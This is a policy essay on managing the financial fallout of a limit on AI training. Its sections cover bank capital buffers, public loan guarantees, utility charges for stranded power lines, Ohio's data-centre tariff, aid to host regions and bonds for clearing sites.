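Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and must hold capital worth 10% of them. It has exactly $10 billion of capital and loses $1 billion on loans to data centres. Its remaining $9 billion supports only $90 billion of loans, so it has to cut its remaining $99 billion of loans by $9 billion, and it may do that by refusing credit to businesses unconnected with AI. If the supervisor lowers the requirement to 8%, the bank needs only about $7.9 billion of capital and can go on lending.

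Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy*, simulated a severe downturn for European banks with and without the release of capital buffers. Banks that were free to cut lending improved their capital ratios only slightly, and the cuts made the downturn worse. When regulators released the buffers, banks cut lending less and output fell less.

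The buffer has to exist before the limit is announced, and building one takes time because supervisors normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase. But *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that on the day in November when the Bank warned about AI borrowing, it also set out plans to lower capital requirements for domestically focused banks. That may do little harm, since a bank that lends mostly to British households probably has few data-centre loans.

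### What a public guarantee costs

A government could instead promise to cover part of the lenders' losses. Such a guarantee would calm markets on the day of the announcement and cost nothing until someone made a claim, which is why governments like guarantees and tend to underestimate their cost.

Suppose a lender considering a $100 million loan to a data centre sees a 10% chance of a ban that would cost it half the money. Its expected loss is $5 million. If the government guarantees 80% of any loss, the lender's expected loss falls to $1 million and taxpayers take on the other $4 million. The lender can then charge less interest or finance a weaker project.

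German savings banks offer some evidence that lenders respond this way. They had public guarantees until 2005, when Germany abolished the guarantees under pressure from the European Commission. Reint Gropp, Christian Gruendl and Andre Guettler found that the savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers and charged the others more. Germany's larger public banks had four years' notice, and debt they issued before the deadline could keep its guarantee. They borrowed heavily during that time, and several put some of the money into American mortgage securities that later collapsed.

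A guarantee for AI loans would cause the same rush and help build capacity that the limit would soon strand. If a government offers one at all, it should cover only loans made before a cut-off date, leave lenders with a meaningful share of each loss, and charge a fee. In the example, a fair fee would be $4 million. Emergency lending by the central bank is a safer alternative for banks, because it helps a solvent bank that is short of cash without paying for its bad loans.

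### How customers come to pay for unused power lines

Canepa and Koranyi report that anger over data centres and rising electricity costs helped the Democrats win November's US midterm elections. Some of that anger is about costs that customers will be paying for decades. In much of the United States, regulated utilities build power lines and plants with their own and borrowed money and recover the cost through customers' bills. Each year, the regulator lets them charge for running costs, a share of the construction cost and a return on the part not yet recovered.

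For example, a utility might spend $1 billion on lines and substations for data centres, recover the cost over 40 years and earn an 8% return. In the first year it would charge $105 million, made up of $25 million for depreciation and $80 million for the return. If the data centres closed after five years, $875 million would still be outstanding and the next year's charge would be $95 million, or $95 each if spread over a million other customers.

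The regulator could refuse to let the utility charge customers for lines that nobody uses, and American courts have generally allowed such refusals. The utility's shareholders would then bear the loss, but they would want a higher return on the next line, including one built for a hospital or a housing estate, so customers would still pay something.

### The bonds that paid for a New Mexico coal plant

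Coal plants left utilities with the same problem, and several states refinanced the unrecovered cost. The Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM) closed the San Juan coal plant in 2022. Under a 2019 state law, regulators had authorised it to sell up to $361 million of bonds. About $283 million was for its unrecovered investment and $29 million for clearing the plant and restoring the mine. Roughly $20 million was for severance pay and retraining, and a similar sum was for developing the local economy. The rest was for issuing the bonds.

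Such bonds carry low interest because the state guarantees bondholders a charge on every customer's bill. Customers can't avoid the charge by switching supplier, and it rises if electricity sales fall. Without the bonds, customers would pay the utility's normal return, which includes a profit for shareholders. Repaying $300 million over 20 years in equal instalments costs about $33 million a year at a utility return of 9%, but $26 million at a bond rate of 6%. Customers save a fifth, and the utility gets its money back at once but loses the future profit.

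PNM delayed the saving by not selling the bonds until November 2023, more than a year after the plant closed. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and it sold $343 million of them at between 5.6% and 6.0%. Customers had meanwhile kept paying for the closed plant, and a settlement gave them $115 million in credits.

This method reduces what customers pay for a stranded asset, but they still pay for it. It would work poorly for retiring chips because their owners have no captive customers to charge. It could help with power lines and substations if a regulator first collected whatever the data centre owed.

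### What Ohio now asks of data centres

In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered the utility AEP Ohio to create a separate tariff for data centres. The regulator said it aimed to protect other customers from paying for underused equipment (PUCO, 2025). The tariff requires data centres of at least 25 megawatts (MW) to pay for most of the capacity they reserve, even if they don't use it.

The minimum payment is based on up to 85% of reserved capacity, compared with 65% under the old tariff (summary by the law firm Vorys). A new site can take up to four years to reach full demand, and the contract then runs for at least eight more years. Payments in the first four years are based on 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of reserved capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

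Suppose a data centre reserves 100 MW at an illustrative price of $100,000 per MW a year, and a ban on training cuts its use to 40 MW. Its owner would pay $4 million a year if charged only for the capacity used, $6.5 million under the old minimum and $8.5 million under the new one. The owner could also leave early for a fee of three years' minimum payments, here $25.5 million. According to Data Center Frontier, this option is available only after eight years, so an owner that wanted to leave in year five would have to keep paying.

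The collateral rules may matter more than the percentages. Vorys notes that AEP Ohio asks for more security from data centres that lack a strong credit rating and large cash reserves. AI developers and small chip-rental companies are the least likely to have either, and a limit on training would hurt them most. A special-purpose company whose only asset is one building should also have to provide security, whoever its tenant is.

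The regulator rejected a rival settlement backed by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complains that neither AEP nor the regulator produced any analysis showing that the minimum payments were needed. The association's expert testified that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars. AEP has told investors that the minimum payments are raising its revenue, which fits the complaint, although payments that protect other customers would also raise revenue.

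The tariff has at least discouraged speculative requests. After it took effect, the data-centre demand waiting to connect to AEP Ohio's network fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. This reduces the risk that the utility will build lines for doubtful projects and that those lines will go unused.

The main weakness under a planned limit is the length of the contract, because 70% of the cost of a line with a 40-year life is still outstanding after 12 years. A regulator could require data centres to pay for their own substations in advance, or to cover the remaining cost when they leave. It should also state in the tariff that a change in the law does not cancel the minimum payment, because data centres' lawyers would argue that it does.

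### Aid for places that lose an employer

The German Coal Commission wanted the mining districts to agree to the closures and secured funding for those districts. A 2020 law promised up to €40 billion by 2038 to Lusatia, the Rhineland and the area around Leipzig. The states get €14 billion for local projects, and the federal government can spend up to €26 billion on railways, research institutes and government offices that it moves to these regions. Coal workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs can receive monthly payments for up to five years until they qualify for a pension. Germany set aside up to €4.8 billion for these payments.

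About 20,000 people worked directly in lignite at the time, so the regional aid came to around €2 million per job. It is still unclear whether the aid works. The research institutes IWH and RWI evaluated the programme for the government and concluded in 2023 that it was too early to measure an effect on employment or growth. Joachim Ragnitz, an economist at the ifo Institute in Dresden, has criticised the states for spending money on local amenities that will not replace the mining industry. The payments to older workers are easier to defend because they go directly to people who lost wages.

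A data centre provides far fewer permanent jobs than a coal mine. The Decoder reports that the governor of Maine expected a $550 million project to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. She was defending her veto of a ban on such projects, so she had no reason to understate the figures. Louisiana's officials announced about 500 permanent jobs at Meta's $27 billion Hyperion site, or $54 million of investment per job.

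Local governments depend much more on the tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, has estimated that they bring in nearly $900 million a year in tax, close to what the county government spends on its own operations. Much of that comes from a tax on the computers inside them, so the revenue falls as they age.

Suppose a county taxes computers at 4% of their assessed value, and assesses them at 50% of the purchase price in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a schedule much like Loudoun's. A data centre with $1 billion of new chips and 100 staff earning $90,000 each pays $9 million in wages and $20 million in tax in the first year. If a freeze stops the owner from replacing the chips, the tax falls to $4 million by the fifth year, even though the data centre stays open and keeps all its permanent staff.

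Aid to host regions should therefore begin when chip purchases stop, and most of it should go to replacing tax revenue. A national government could pay each county a shrinking share of its lost revenue for about five years, giving it time to cut its budget or attract other taxpayers. Builders would need help sooner, and for a shorter time, because many travel from site to site anyway. A scheme like Germany's for workers close to retirement would reach very few people.

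### Clearing the site

American and German law both require mining companies to restore the land they mine. In the United States, a company must provide a bond before it starts mining, so that the state can pay for the restoration if the company can't. But some states accepted "self-bonds", which were little more than the company's own promise to pay. When Peabody, Arch and Alpha went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds, and the states would have had almost nothing to collect if the companies had closed for good.

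A few American local governments have started to require something similar from data centres. Columbia Law School describes a rule in Susquehanna County, Pennsylvania, that requires owners to provide a bond and to clear a site within 12 months of the end of its useful life, removing hazardous materials, cabling and electrical components. Columbia proposes that states require a clean-up plan before construction and bind any later owner to it.

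The coal bankruptcies suggest that a county should require cash or a bond from an independent insurer to cover the cost of clearance, even from a very profitable company. The county should also ignore the chips' resale value when it sets the amount, because a limit on training would lower their price just when the county needed the money.

A 12-month deadline could conflict with an AI treaty. Under the MIRI draft, owners may destroy chips only under supervision, but a county that orders a quick clearance might send thousands of chips to a scrap dealer before an inspector arrives. The clean-up plan should require the owner to hand the chips to inspectors first. It should also say whether a cluster that is switched off but may restart has reached the end of its useful life. Otherwise an owner could leave the building idle for years by claiming that the cluster is in reserve.

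The power connection is often worth keeping. Companies have reused the connections of old coal plants for solar farms and batteries, and Columbia suggests that a state could take over an abandoned data centre's grid equipment for new renewable projects. A new user of the connection also takes over the payments that would otherwise fall on the utility's other customers.
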